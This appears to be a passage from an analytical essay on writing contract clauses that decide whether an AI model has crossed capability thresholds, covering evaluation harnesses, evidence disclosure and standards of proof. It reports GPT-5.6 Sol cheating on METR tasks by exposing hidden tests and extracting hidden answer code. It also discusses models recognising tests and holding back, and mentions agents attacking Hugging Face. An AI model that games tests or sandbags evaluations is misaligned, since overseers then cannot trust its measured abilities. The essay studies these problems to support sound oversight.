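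Each side should then be able to run the test itself while the other watches. The developer knows which settings suit the model, the licensee knows the work it bought the model for, and each has a reason to catch the other's mistakes. Party-run tests also save the panel time. Suppose the two sides agree on 170 of the 200 jobs, where the model succeeded in 700 of 850 attempts. On the other 30 jobs, the developer reports 130 successes in 150 attempts and the licensee reports 50, which gives the totals of 83% and 75% in the original dispute. The panel can repeat just those 150 attempts, and the model passes if at least 100 succeed. The panel should also repeat a few of the agreed jobs, chosen at random, in case both sides made the same mistake.

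Finally, both sides disclose the logs of every attempt, including runs they abandoned. Otherwise the developer could run the test ten times and disclose only the run that scored above 80%. Reading the logs is a large job. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent only six days at OpenAI when they investigated it after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A panel with logs from 1,000 attempts at week-long jobs would have the same difficulty, but it could closely read a random sample and every attempt that either party challenges.

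### A failure proves less than a success

A failed test may show only that the testers set the model up badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example. GPT-5.6 Sol at first did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score tripled when OpenAI turned on two settings, one that let the model keep its reasoning from step to step and one that condensed long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

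Successes can mislead too, because the model may have seen the answers in training or had help from an engineer. But a tester can check a success by examining how the model achieved it, whereas ruling out an ability would require trying everything that might bring it out.

For this reason, the party that gains from a high score should choose the prompts and settings. In the software licence, that party is the developer, which also knows the model best. In the hosting contract, it is the cloud provider, so the provider's specialists or an independent team should do the elicitation. Otherwise the developer could produce a low score by making little effort, and it would be hard to prove that it had done so deliberately.

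Whoever does the elicitation should use separate practice jobs and finalize the settings before the real test. If the developer could try 50 prompts on the 200 test jobs and report the best result, part of the reported improvement would be luck.

A finding that a model has *not* crossed a threshold should require a minimum effort, and the right minimum depends on whose use of the model the contract is about. These are possible starting points:

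| | Software licence | Hosting contract |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | What a large customer would spend on the job | What a well-funded criminal group could spend |
| Attempts | Five at each job, all counted | 150 at each simulated break-in, where one success is enough |
| Tools | Those in the agreed harness | Any that an attacker could buy or download |
| Further training | None, unless customers can do it | Enough to stop the model refusing |

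The large number of attempts in the hosting contract follows from simple arithmetic. If a model succeeds with probability p in each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the model completes a certain break-in 2% of the time. Ten attempts would all fail about 82% of the time, and a careless tester would then report that the model can't do it. A tester needs 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. An intruder can let the model run all night, so a 2% success rate can be enough.

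The developer might object that skilled elicitation is unrealistic because the hosting threshold concerns help for an untrained person, but a skilled person can work out the right prompt once and post it online for others. Training the model further for the test is harder to justify if customers can't train it and the weights stay secret. It is still useful when the model refuses the test tasks, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done them. The developer will normally have to run this training itself, on data the panel chooses.

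A panel can reach a "not crossed" finding with less testing when a model differs little from one that testers have already examined thoroughly. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier OpenAI models partly because it believed that the architecture and training incentives had not changed in ways that affected the risk. A panel could reason the same way if the developer disclosed its changes. But the panel should compare each new model with the last one that had a full test, not just with its immediate predecessor.

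A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that earlier research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that this can happen. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. If a model holds back in tests, more attempts and a bigger budget may not reveal what it can do. Testers can make the tasks look more like ordinary work and compare the results with logs of real use, but they can't rule out that the model is holding back. A negative finding should therefore record the testing effort behind it, and the parties should be able to reopen it if someone later gets the same checkpoint to pass.

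### GPT-5.6 Sol: three time horizons

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how both sides in a dispute could cite true numbers. METR used its usual software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

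The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts. Suppose the software licence ended when a model's time horizon reached 12 hours:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Time horizon | Does the licence end? |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | No |
| Leave out | 71 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Yes |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The middle figure is the least certain, because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Its 95% range runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

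One sentence in the licence would have chosen between the three figures:

> An attempt counts as a failure if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids, and the panel may not exclude that attempt.

The licensee would then win with 11.3 hours, subject to any terms in the contract on statistical error. This is the sensible rule for a software licence, since a customer who asks for a working program has no use for one that only passes the tests. The rule may underrate the model, which might have solved the task legitimately if there had been no shortcut. To correct for this, the parties could let the custodian close the loophole and give the model another attempt.

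The sentence doesn't settle whether the model cheated in a particular attempt. METR says its result depends heavily on how it detects cheating, and that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The panel should therefore set the wording in the protocol and read the log of every successful attempt on the longest tasks, where a few attempts can change the result.

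The parties to the hosting contract would want nearly the opposite rule. A model that finds hidden source code in a test environment has shown some of the skill an intruder needs. The contract should count that as a success, even if the route was unexpected, unless the model only altered its own score.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. A panel that may consider only the agreed test could not use such evidence, so the parties should decide whether to allow it when the test does not give a usable result.

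### GPT-6 Astra: two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had tested the model with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

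| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

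If an investor owed a developer $1 billion once a model scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3, the developer would cite 99.9%, as OpenAI did when it announced that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling. The investor would cite 62.7%. Every result with the Provider Adapter is above 90% and every result with the Standard harness is far below it, so the dispute would be entirely about which harness counts.

ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as answers to different questions. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with its own company's tools. An investor who wants to know whether the developer is ahead of its rivals should choose the first, and one who cares about the product customers will use should probably choose the second. For the rivals' comparison, the contract could have provided:

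> The score is the model's highest result on the Semi-Private games, at any reasoning effort, with the harness that ARC Prize used for its leaderboard on the date of this contract. Results with any other harness do not count.

Under that wording, a contract signed before September would use the 62.7% score, and no payment would be due. The words "at any reasoning effort" would matter if the threshold were 60%, because Astra passed that level only at the maximum setting. The date also matters because ARC Prize decided to report both harnesses on its leaderboard only after testing Astra.

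A computing budget is a poor measure of effort by itself. In the table, the most expensive run cost almost $50,000 and scored 35.2%, while the cheapest cost about $17,000 and scored 98.6%. A tester who spent the larger sum could truthfully claim to have tried hard, yet would have missed most of what the model could do. An effort clause should therefore require testers to try different harnesses and settings until further changes stop improving the result.

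Comparisons between models need the same care. Some press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only the lower figure came from the Standard harness. If a contract required a payment when a new model scored ten times as high as its predecessor, those figures would trigger it, because their ratio is almost 13. With the Standard harness for both models, the ratio is about eight, which is too low to trigger the payment.

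A harness fixed when the contract is signed, like the one in the specimen trigger, may become unfair to models built to work with newer tools. The parties could let the developer supply an adapter, provided the panel checks it for anything that helps with the particular jobs in the test. The developer would have to submit the adapter before the test, so that it couldn't choose between harnesses after seeing the scores.

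### How much outsiders get to see

A tester with ordinary API access sees only what a customer sees. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also had the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can help show whether the model succeeded legitimately. Someone has to examine training data and internal records, probably at the developer's offices, to find out whether the developer trained on the test jobs or submitted a weaker checkpoint.

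In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. These *embedded evaluators* work inside the company but for another organisation.

Anthropic began giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access in October, starting with six people. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but can't veto its findings. Anthropic's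 other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of its three tiers of access need approval to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations and tighter limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who runs another safety group, complained that the assessors have a very narrow scope and no access to the company's internal messages. Apollo's team can freely interview only employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026),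 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, and the restrictions support his argument.

These arrangements help a licensee or cloud provider negotiate a threshold clause, because a developer that already lets outsiders examine checkpoints and training records can't easily claim that a neutral panel would be an unacceptable security risk. The licensee or provider can ask for the access that METR has at Anthropic, limited to one model and the few weeks the determination takes.

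But the counterparty can't rely on the embedded evaluators alone. The developer chooses them and they investigate safety, so they may never run the 200 software jobs. Their reports may also omit evidence a panel needs. Apollo, for example, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It adds that OpenAI's review led to no changes in METR's conclusions.

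A contract can reduce this problem by requiring the developer to release its evaluators from confidentiality for a determination, so that they can give the panel their full results in private, even if those results are never published.

### Trade secrets and dangerous results

A cloud provider with its own models could learn a lot from a developer's training records. It could also use answers from the developer's model to train a cheaper imitation (*distillation*). The licensee has secrets too, especially if some of the test jobs come from its own software.

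A secure test room is the simplest protection. The tests run on the developer's computers in a room that the panel controls, and nobody takes away weights, transcripts or copies of the jobs. Each side can send an engineer to watch and take notes, which the panel checks before the engineer leaves. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure, on-site environment in its protocols, so developers should find the idea familiar.

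The parties can then divide the evidence by who may see it. Both see the protocol, the scores and the reasons for the decision. Their outside lawyers and technical advisers also see the transcripts, after promising not to share them with their clients. The most sensitive material, such as training data and details of the model's design, goes only to the panel.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how this last, expert-only tier can work. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received the unredacted text and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. It also tried to mark each place where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions. In a 2025 METR review, the non-public evidence included internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

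Secret evidence can be unfair to a licensee, which can't correct a mistake it never sees. Suppose the developer shows the panel records suggesting that the licensee's engineers used an outdated version of the model in their trial. The licensee might have a good explanation, but it can't give one unless it knows about the claim. The panel should give the excluded party a summary with enough detail to answer. It should also be able to overrule a claim of secrecy, whereas METR, in its role at Anthropic, can only dispute a redaction publicly.

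Some of the evidence in the hosting dispute is dangerous. The transcript of a successful break-in may contain usable instructions, so it should stay in the test room, and the decision should report only how many attempts succeeded. If the model finds a flaw in widely used software, the panel should tell its maker before anyone else learns of it.

A developer may want time to repair a problem before others hear of it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is reasonable for a public report. But in a contract dispute, the panel should promptly tell the cloud provider that the model failed, because the provider is running it. A repaired model is a new version, and the developer can ask for a new test.

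### OpenAI and Anthropic's plan to test each other's models

Competitors can test each other's models when little depends on the result. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in summer 2025 and shared the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Each gave the other special API access to versions of its models with fewer safeguards, according to AINews.

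A binding contract proved harder to reach. On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had negotiated over one earlier in the year. According to *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, the Korean broadcaster SBS's account of that report, each company would test the other's commercially available models through an API and keep none of its data.

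Accounts of what happened next conflict. SBS reported that a person familiar with the talks didn't know whether the companies had completed the agreement before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment. Mint described the negotiations as ongoing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a second-hand report that the companies abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. That report is unconfirmed, though it is consistent with The Information's headline, which described the companies only as nearing a deal.

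There are several plausible obstacles. Ehsan suggests the companies may have worried about trade secrets and distillation. He also points to liability, because if a company releases a model after a competitor has warned it in writing, anyone who later sues could use the warning as evidence. Amodei has worried that cooperation between leading developers could break competition law. Paying subscribers sued on 20 September over the industry's calls to coordinate the pace of development, which suggests the risk was real.

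A threshold clause may need to provide more access than this agreement did, because the model in dispute is often unreleased and the licensee or cloud provider wants to see logs as well as the model's answers. But parties to a licence have a stronger reason to agree, since without a test neither can prove its case. They should settle the terms of access when they sign, before either knows what the tests will show. If they can't accept each other as testers, each can write its own tests and have the panel run them.

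### When a party withholds evidence

An *adverse inference* is an assumption that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. Courts and arbitrators can often draw one, and the parties should expressly give an expert the same power.

Suppose the hosting contract lets the cloud provider suspend any model that completes at least 30 of 100 simulated break-ins. The logs show 24 successes and 64 failures, but the developer has deleted the other 12 logs. If the panel ignores the missing attempts, the model stays online, which gives developers a reason to delete damaging logs. If the panel draws an adverse inference and assumes that the missing attempts succeeded, the total is 36 and the provider can suspend the model.

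The same inference works in the opposite direction in the software licence, because the developer wants a high score. The panel would count the developer's missing attempts as failures. If the licensee has withheld the logs of its trial, the panel can assume that they show the model doing well.

The panel first has to know that a record is missing. A developer could keep a register of its checkpoints and test runs and send the custodian a copy every month, so that any gap would be visible. The panel should also ask for the specific record and give the party a chance to explain its absence. If a log never existed, or a power failure destroyed it, its absence is weak evidence of what the model can do.

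Secrecy is the hardest excuse to judge. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. In a contract dispute this exception would be too wide, since a developer can describe almost anything about its best model as intellectual property. A developer that claims secrecy should have to offer the evidence to the panel alone. If it refuses, the panel can draw an adverse inference.

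The inference should cover only the point the missing evidence concerns. Clause 7 of the specimen is harsher, because a party that withholds a whole model to affect the result loses the determination outright. Applying clause 7 requires proof of motive, which an arbitrator decides under clause 12. A missing log usually calls for a smaller remedy that the panel can apply at once, without deciding whether anyone acted in bad faith.

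### Specimen evidence clauses

These clauses continue the software licence and are equally untested:

> **(14)** Within five working days after it finishes training a model, the Developer gives the Custodian the hash of the final weights and of any earlier checkpoint it has tested. The Developer keeps the weights and all test logs until 12 months after the licence ends. **(15)** Before the first run, the members fix in writing the model's settings, tools and safeguards, and the rules for crashes and restarts. They may change these later only if both parties agree. **(16)** An attempt counts as a failure if the model exploits a fault in the Test or uses a method that the job forbids. **(17)** Each party may run the Test once while the other watches, and must give the members the log of every attempt. The members repeat any job whose result a party disputes. **(18)** The members may find that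 the Trigger has not occurred only if the Developer has had ten working days to choose prompts and settings using the practice jobs in Schedule E. **(19)** A party may restrict confidential evidence to the members, who give the other party a summary it can answer. The members may lift the restriction. **(20)** If a party controls relevant evidence and, without good reason, does not show it even to the members, the members may assume that the evidence would have counted against that party on the point it concerns.

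The hosting contract needs a stricter version of clause 18, because the developer there benefits from a failed test:

> Before the members may find that the Trigger has not occurred, an independent team must have made at least 150 attempts at each simulated break-in that the model has not completed. The team may use any publicly available tool and may require further training to stop the model from refusing. It continues until two changes of method in a row produce no new break-in.

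The developer will object to the cost of this clause, so the parties could cap the total spending or share it. They should set any cap after pricing the 150 attempts, since a low cap would bring back the weak tests the clause is meant to prevent.

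## Deciding when the evidence is uncertain

Even a well-run test can leave a panel unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the contract needs two more rules. The *burden of proof* determines which party must prove its case, and so loses if the evidence is too weak. The *standard of proof* sets how sure the panel must be before that party wins.

Suppose the panel in the software dispute thinks it 60% likely that the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer has to prove that a crossing is more likely than not, the licence ends. If the developer has to prove it with 75% certainty, the licence continues. But if the licensee has to prove with 75% certainty that the model has not crossed, the licence ends, because the panel thinks that only 40% likely. Neither side can meet the 75% standard, so whichever side bears the burden of proof loses.

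### Who has to prove it

In 2001 Tyson Foods tried to back out of buying IBP, a meatpacker. It claimed, among other things, that IBP had suffered a *material adverse effect*, a loss serious enough to release the buyer. The judge, Leo Strine, ordered Tyson to go through with the purchase.

The law firm Katten reports that the standard of proof decided the case. Under New York law, which the contract named, IBP could get that order by showing that its case was more likely than not right. Tyson argued for Delaware law, which requires the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, and Strine noted that IBP would not have met it. Mondaq's *Delaware court provides further guidance on material adverse effect clauses* emphasizes the burden of proof, reporting that Strine would have decided the other way if that burden had been on IBP. The two accounts differ on who had to prove what about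 the adverse effect, but in both a rule of proof determined who won.

In a later Delaware case, *Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008), the court also made the buyer prove the adverse effect, "absent clear language to the contrary". A threshold clause is similar because it releases one party from its duties if a disputed fact is true. If the contract doesn't assign the burden of proof, a Delaware court would therefore probably place it on the developer in the software licence and on the cloud provider in the hosting contract.

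That default suits the licence, because the developer has the evidence and wants the finding. It suits the hosting contract badly, because the provider would have to prove a danger using tests and logs that the developer controls. If the contract lets the provider suspend a model "if it has crossed the threshold", the provider probably has to prove that it has. The parties could shift that burden to the developer by letting the provider suspend a model "unless the developer shows that it has not".

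Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, point out that commercial contracts already contain terms on burdens and standards of proof. They argue that parties can gain by tailoring these rules, since cheaper litigation makes vague terms more practical. They also discuss less direct methods, such as agreeing in advance which party would have to sue.

However, a judge might not follow such a term. Adams Drafting's *Don't Use a "Can Reasonably Demonstrate" Standard* warns that it is uncertain whether parties can replace a court's burden of proof with their own. The risk is probably smaller with an expert panel, because its authority comes from the contract.

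### One estimate, three answers

In January 2026, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 214 minutes, with a 95% interval of 117 to 480 minutes. METR calculates the interval with a *bootstrap*, repeatedly drawing a random set of tasks and attempts from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculating the time horizon each time.

Suppose a licence ends when a model's time horizon reaches 180 minutes. The table applies three possible rules to METR's January estimate and to its earlier one, which used fewer tasks.

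| The model has crossed if... | January 2026: 214 minutes (117–480) | Earlier tasks: 138 minutes (68–281) |
|---|---|---|
| the best estimate is above 180 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| the whole interval is above 180 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| the interval reaches above 180, so nobody can rule out a crossing | Crossed | Crossed |

The best-estimate rule is the easiest to apply, but small revisions to the estimate can reverse the result. METR's March correction of up to 20% could reverse it here, because any cut above 16% would bring GPT-5's 214 minutes below the 180-minute threshold. A cut of that size would not change the result under the other two rules, because the threshold would still be well inside the interval.

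Those two rules determine who bears the burden of proof and how high the standard is. Requiring the whole interval to be above 180 makes the developer prove to a high standard that the model has crossed the threshold, while a "cannot rule out" rule makes the licensee prove to a similar standard that it has not. With an interval as wide as GPT-5's, neither party could meet its burden.

A percentage would give the parties more choice. If the panel treats METR's interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that GPT-5's true time horizon exceeds 180 minutes is roughly 70% on the January figures and 23% on the earlier ones. These chances are approximate because a confidence interval does not strictly give a probability. METR says its intervals allow for the choice of tasks but not for mistakes in the estimated length of each task. A contract that sets a percentage should therefore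 let the panel adjust for known errors that the published interval omits.

### How the number of attempts changes the result

A rule that looks at the ends of an interval depends on the size of the test as well as on the model. Suppose a model must have a success rate above 50%, and the contract requires the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed that figure. The *Wilson interval* is a common way to calculate the range around a pass rate:

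| Result | Pass rate | Wilson interval | Is the lower end above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 passes in 100 attempts | 60% | About 50.2% to 69.1% | Yes |
| 30 passes in 50 attempts | 60% | About 46.2% to 72.4% | No |

For a pass rate s, a threshold T and n attempts, the lower end is above the threshold when

(s − T) / √(T(1 − T)/n) > 1.96.

The left side is 2.0 with 100 attempts and about 1.4 with 50, so the party that wants a finding of "crossed" gains from a larger test, while its opponent can win by keeping the test small. A "cannot rule out" rule reverses these incentives, because a small test leaves a wide interval that easily reaches above the threshold. This is useful in the hosting contract, where the developer would need to allow more testing to clear its model.

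METR's figures show the same effect. When METR moved to a new task set with about twice as many long tasks, its best estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose only from 289 to 320 minutes, but the lower end of the interval rose from 110 to 170. A contract that compared the lower end with a 150-minute threshold would have put the model below the threshold on the old tasks and above it on the new ones.

The parties also have to agree on what to count in the sample size, n. If all 1,000 attempts in the specimen test count separately, the lower end of the interval around the developer's 83% is above 80%, and the developer wins. If only the 200 jobs count, the lower end falls below 80%, and the developer loses.

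The licensee would have the better argument if the contract concerned software jobs in general. Repeating a job that a model always passes reveals little about other jobs, and models often get the same result every time they attempt a job. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

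The specimen avoids this argument because its trigger is the score on the listed jobs, not the model's ability at all similar work. If the model succeeds in 800 of the 1,000 attempts, it has crossed, even if it might have managed only 790 on another day. Luck can decide a close case, but the parties can see exactly what they have agreed to. The contract should say so:

> **(21)** The score is the share of counted attempts in which the model succeeds. The members do not adjust the score for how the model might have done on other jobs or in other attempts. **(22)** The Developer must prove that the Trigger has occurred. The members treat a disputed fact as proved if it is more likely than not to be true.

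Clause 22 still matters when the facts behind the count are unclear. Suppose the logs show 805 successes, but the panel can't tell whether an engineer helped with 12 of them. Without those 12, the total is 793, so the developer loses unless it can show that the model probably achieved at least seven of the 12 without help.

### Setting the standard by the cost of a mistake

A panel in the hosting dispute can err by suspending a model that has not crossed the threshold or by leaving a model online when it has. Let F be the loss from a wrongful suspension, M the loss from a missed crossing, and p the probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

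If the provider suspends the model, the expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it does not, the expected loss is p × M. Suspension is the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a wrongful suspension costs $20 million in lost sales and a missed crossing costs $180 million in damage to hospitals. Suspending the model then has the lower expected loss if the probability of a crossing is above 20 / 200, or 10%. At exactly 10%, both choices have an expected loss of $18 million. If the two figures are swapped, the cutoff is 90%. The usual civil standard of "more likely than not" is the case where both mistakes cost the same.

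That standard is reasonable for the software licence because much of what one party loses through a mistake goes to the other. If the licence ends when it should have continued, the licensee pays the developer for a model it should have received under the old terms. If it continues when it should have ended, the developer loses a similar sum.

The people who would suffer most from a missed crossing are not parties to the hosting contract. Patients may have operations cancelled and hospitals may lose records, yet neither the developer nor the provider pays for this unless someone successfully sues. If the parties count only their own legal costs and lost business, they might put M at $20 million. With F also at $20 million, the line would be 50%. Adding $160 million to M for harm to outsiders brings the line back to 10%.

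A wrongful suspension can also harm outsiders, such as a hospital that uses the same model to find weaknesses in its own network. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) argues that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. A fair estimate therefore counts the harm to outsiders both from suspending the model wrongly and from failing to suspend it when needed. The parties have little reason to make such an estimate voluntarily, so a low line is more likely if an insurer, a regulator or a large customer asks for it.

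The contract should state the resulting percentage and leave out the formula. Otherwise, during the dispute, the developer will claim that a suspension would ruin it and the provider will predict a catastrophe. The panel will then have to set values for F and M before it can rule on the model.

### A biology trial that both sides could cite

Suppose the hosting contract also lets the provider suspend any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of doing the laboratory work needed to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on a closely related question.

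For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

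The main measure, fixed before the trial, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). Because so few finished, the researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

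The developer would begin with the main measure, on which the AI group did slightly worse. It would add that the researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial, and that even it gives a factor of only 1.4, well short of a doubling. Participants could also switch freely among three companies' models, so the result cannot be attributed to any one of them.

The provider would reply that only nine people finished, and that two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the *odds* of finishing the core tasks. When success is this rare, doubling the odds nearly doubles the chance, so the trial would usually have missed the effect named in the contract. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues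 warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

The provider is right that the trial does not show the models to be safe, but it does not show a doubling either, so the outcome depends on the standard applied. The last column below is a rough calculation from the published ranges, again assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Combined estimate | Effect of AI (95% range) | Chance of any benefit | Rough chance of at least a doubling |
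|---|---|---|---|
| A typical task | 1.42 times (0.74–2.62) | 85.5% | 13% |
| All three core tasks | 1.32 times (0.69–2.35) | 77.8% | 7% |

The provider loses on both rows if it has to show that the model more likely than not doubles the chance of success, and the developer loses on both if it has to show with 95% certainty that the model does not. If a 10% probability of doubling is enough, the provider can suspend the model when the contract is about a typical task but not when it is about the whole sequence, so even with a low standard the contract must state precisely which one triggers suspension.

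The wording of the effect matters just as much. If the contract referred to "any increase" instead of a doubling, the provider would comfortably meet the more-likely-than-not standard on either row. It would then be suspending a model over what Hong and colleagues call a modest benefit.

A panel deciding a dispute in late 2026 should give the trial limited weight in any case, because the disputed model would be more than a year newer than any the trial tested. The trial is more useful for estimating how many people and how much time such a study needs. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the real rates were far lower, so 153 people over eight weeks were too few. Few contracts could wait for a larger trial, so a panel applying a risk threshold will often have to decide on evidence this weak.

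### "Cannot rule out" as a standard

OpenAI applied a precautionary standard to GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for cyberattack capability in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

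OpenAI's evidence was only a few days old, and it called its evaluations preliminary, but it immediately tightened security and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

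On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. Because those problems might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking it, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

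A cloud provider could have acted on 7 August if its contract used the words "cannot rule out", but would have had to wait 25 days if the contract required a finding that the model "meets" the level. Even then, a contract with a risk threshold might not have allowed a suspension, because OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards reduced the danger enough to release the model.

OpenAI's later finding supports its early caution, but the company made both judgements about its own model. One case also can't show how often the same standard would raise a false alarm.

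The main objection to a "cannot rule out" standard is that it would cause false alarms, because almost any model can meet it. Even if a model fails a simulated break-in 20 times in a row, evaluators can't confidently rule out a 10% success rate. Researchers also use the phrase for very wide ranges. METR, for example, could not rule out that correcting errors in its task lengths would lower the leading models' time horizons by anything from 0% to 60%. A cloud provider that wanted to promote its own model could always invoke the standard by pointing to a test that nobody had run.

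The best reply is to confine the standard to temporary measures. The developer then has a strong reason to supply the missing evidence, since this is the quickest way to get the restriction lifted. The provider can also repay lost sales if it was wrong, whereas nobody can undo a break-in at a hospital. OpenAI likewise restricted some work first and made its finding after more tests.

A permanent suspension can justify a higher standard than a short one because it can cost the developer more than many short ones. Customers who might wait three weeks will move to a competitor if the suspension is permanent. If that raised F to $180 million while M stayed at $180 million, the line would rise from 10% to 50%. The short length of a suspension does not justify a low standard by itself, because a short suspension costs the developer less but also prevents less harm, so F and M may shrink in proportion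 and leave the line unchanged.

The hosting contract could therefore set two standards, leaving the procedure for ordering and lifting a temporary restriction to other clauses:

> The Provider may restrict a model temporarily if the evidence shows at least a 10% probability that the model has crossed the threshold. The evidence must include test results or records of actual use. A lack of tests is not enough unless the Developer has refused to allow them. The Provider may suspend a model permanently only if the members find, after a full test, that it has more likely than not crossed the threshold.

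The 10% figure and the requirement for positive evidence replace the words "cannot rule out". The developer would still bear some restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary. If the probabilities are accurate, nine in ten models restricted at a probability of exactly 10% will not have crossed the threshold, and the developer should allow for that when it sets its price.

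## Speed against review: interim measures, deadlines and challenges

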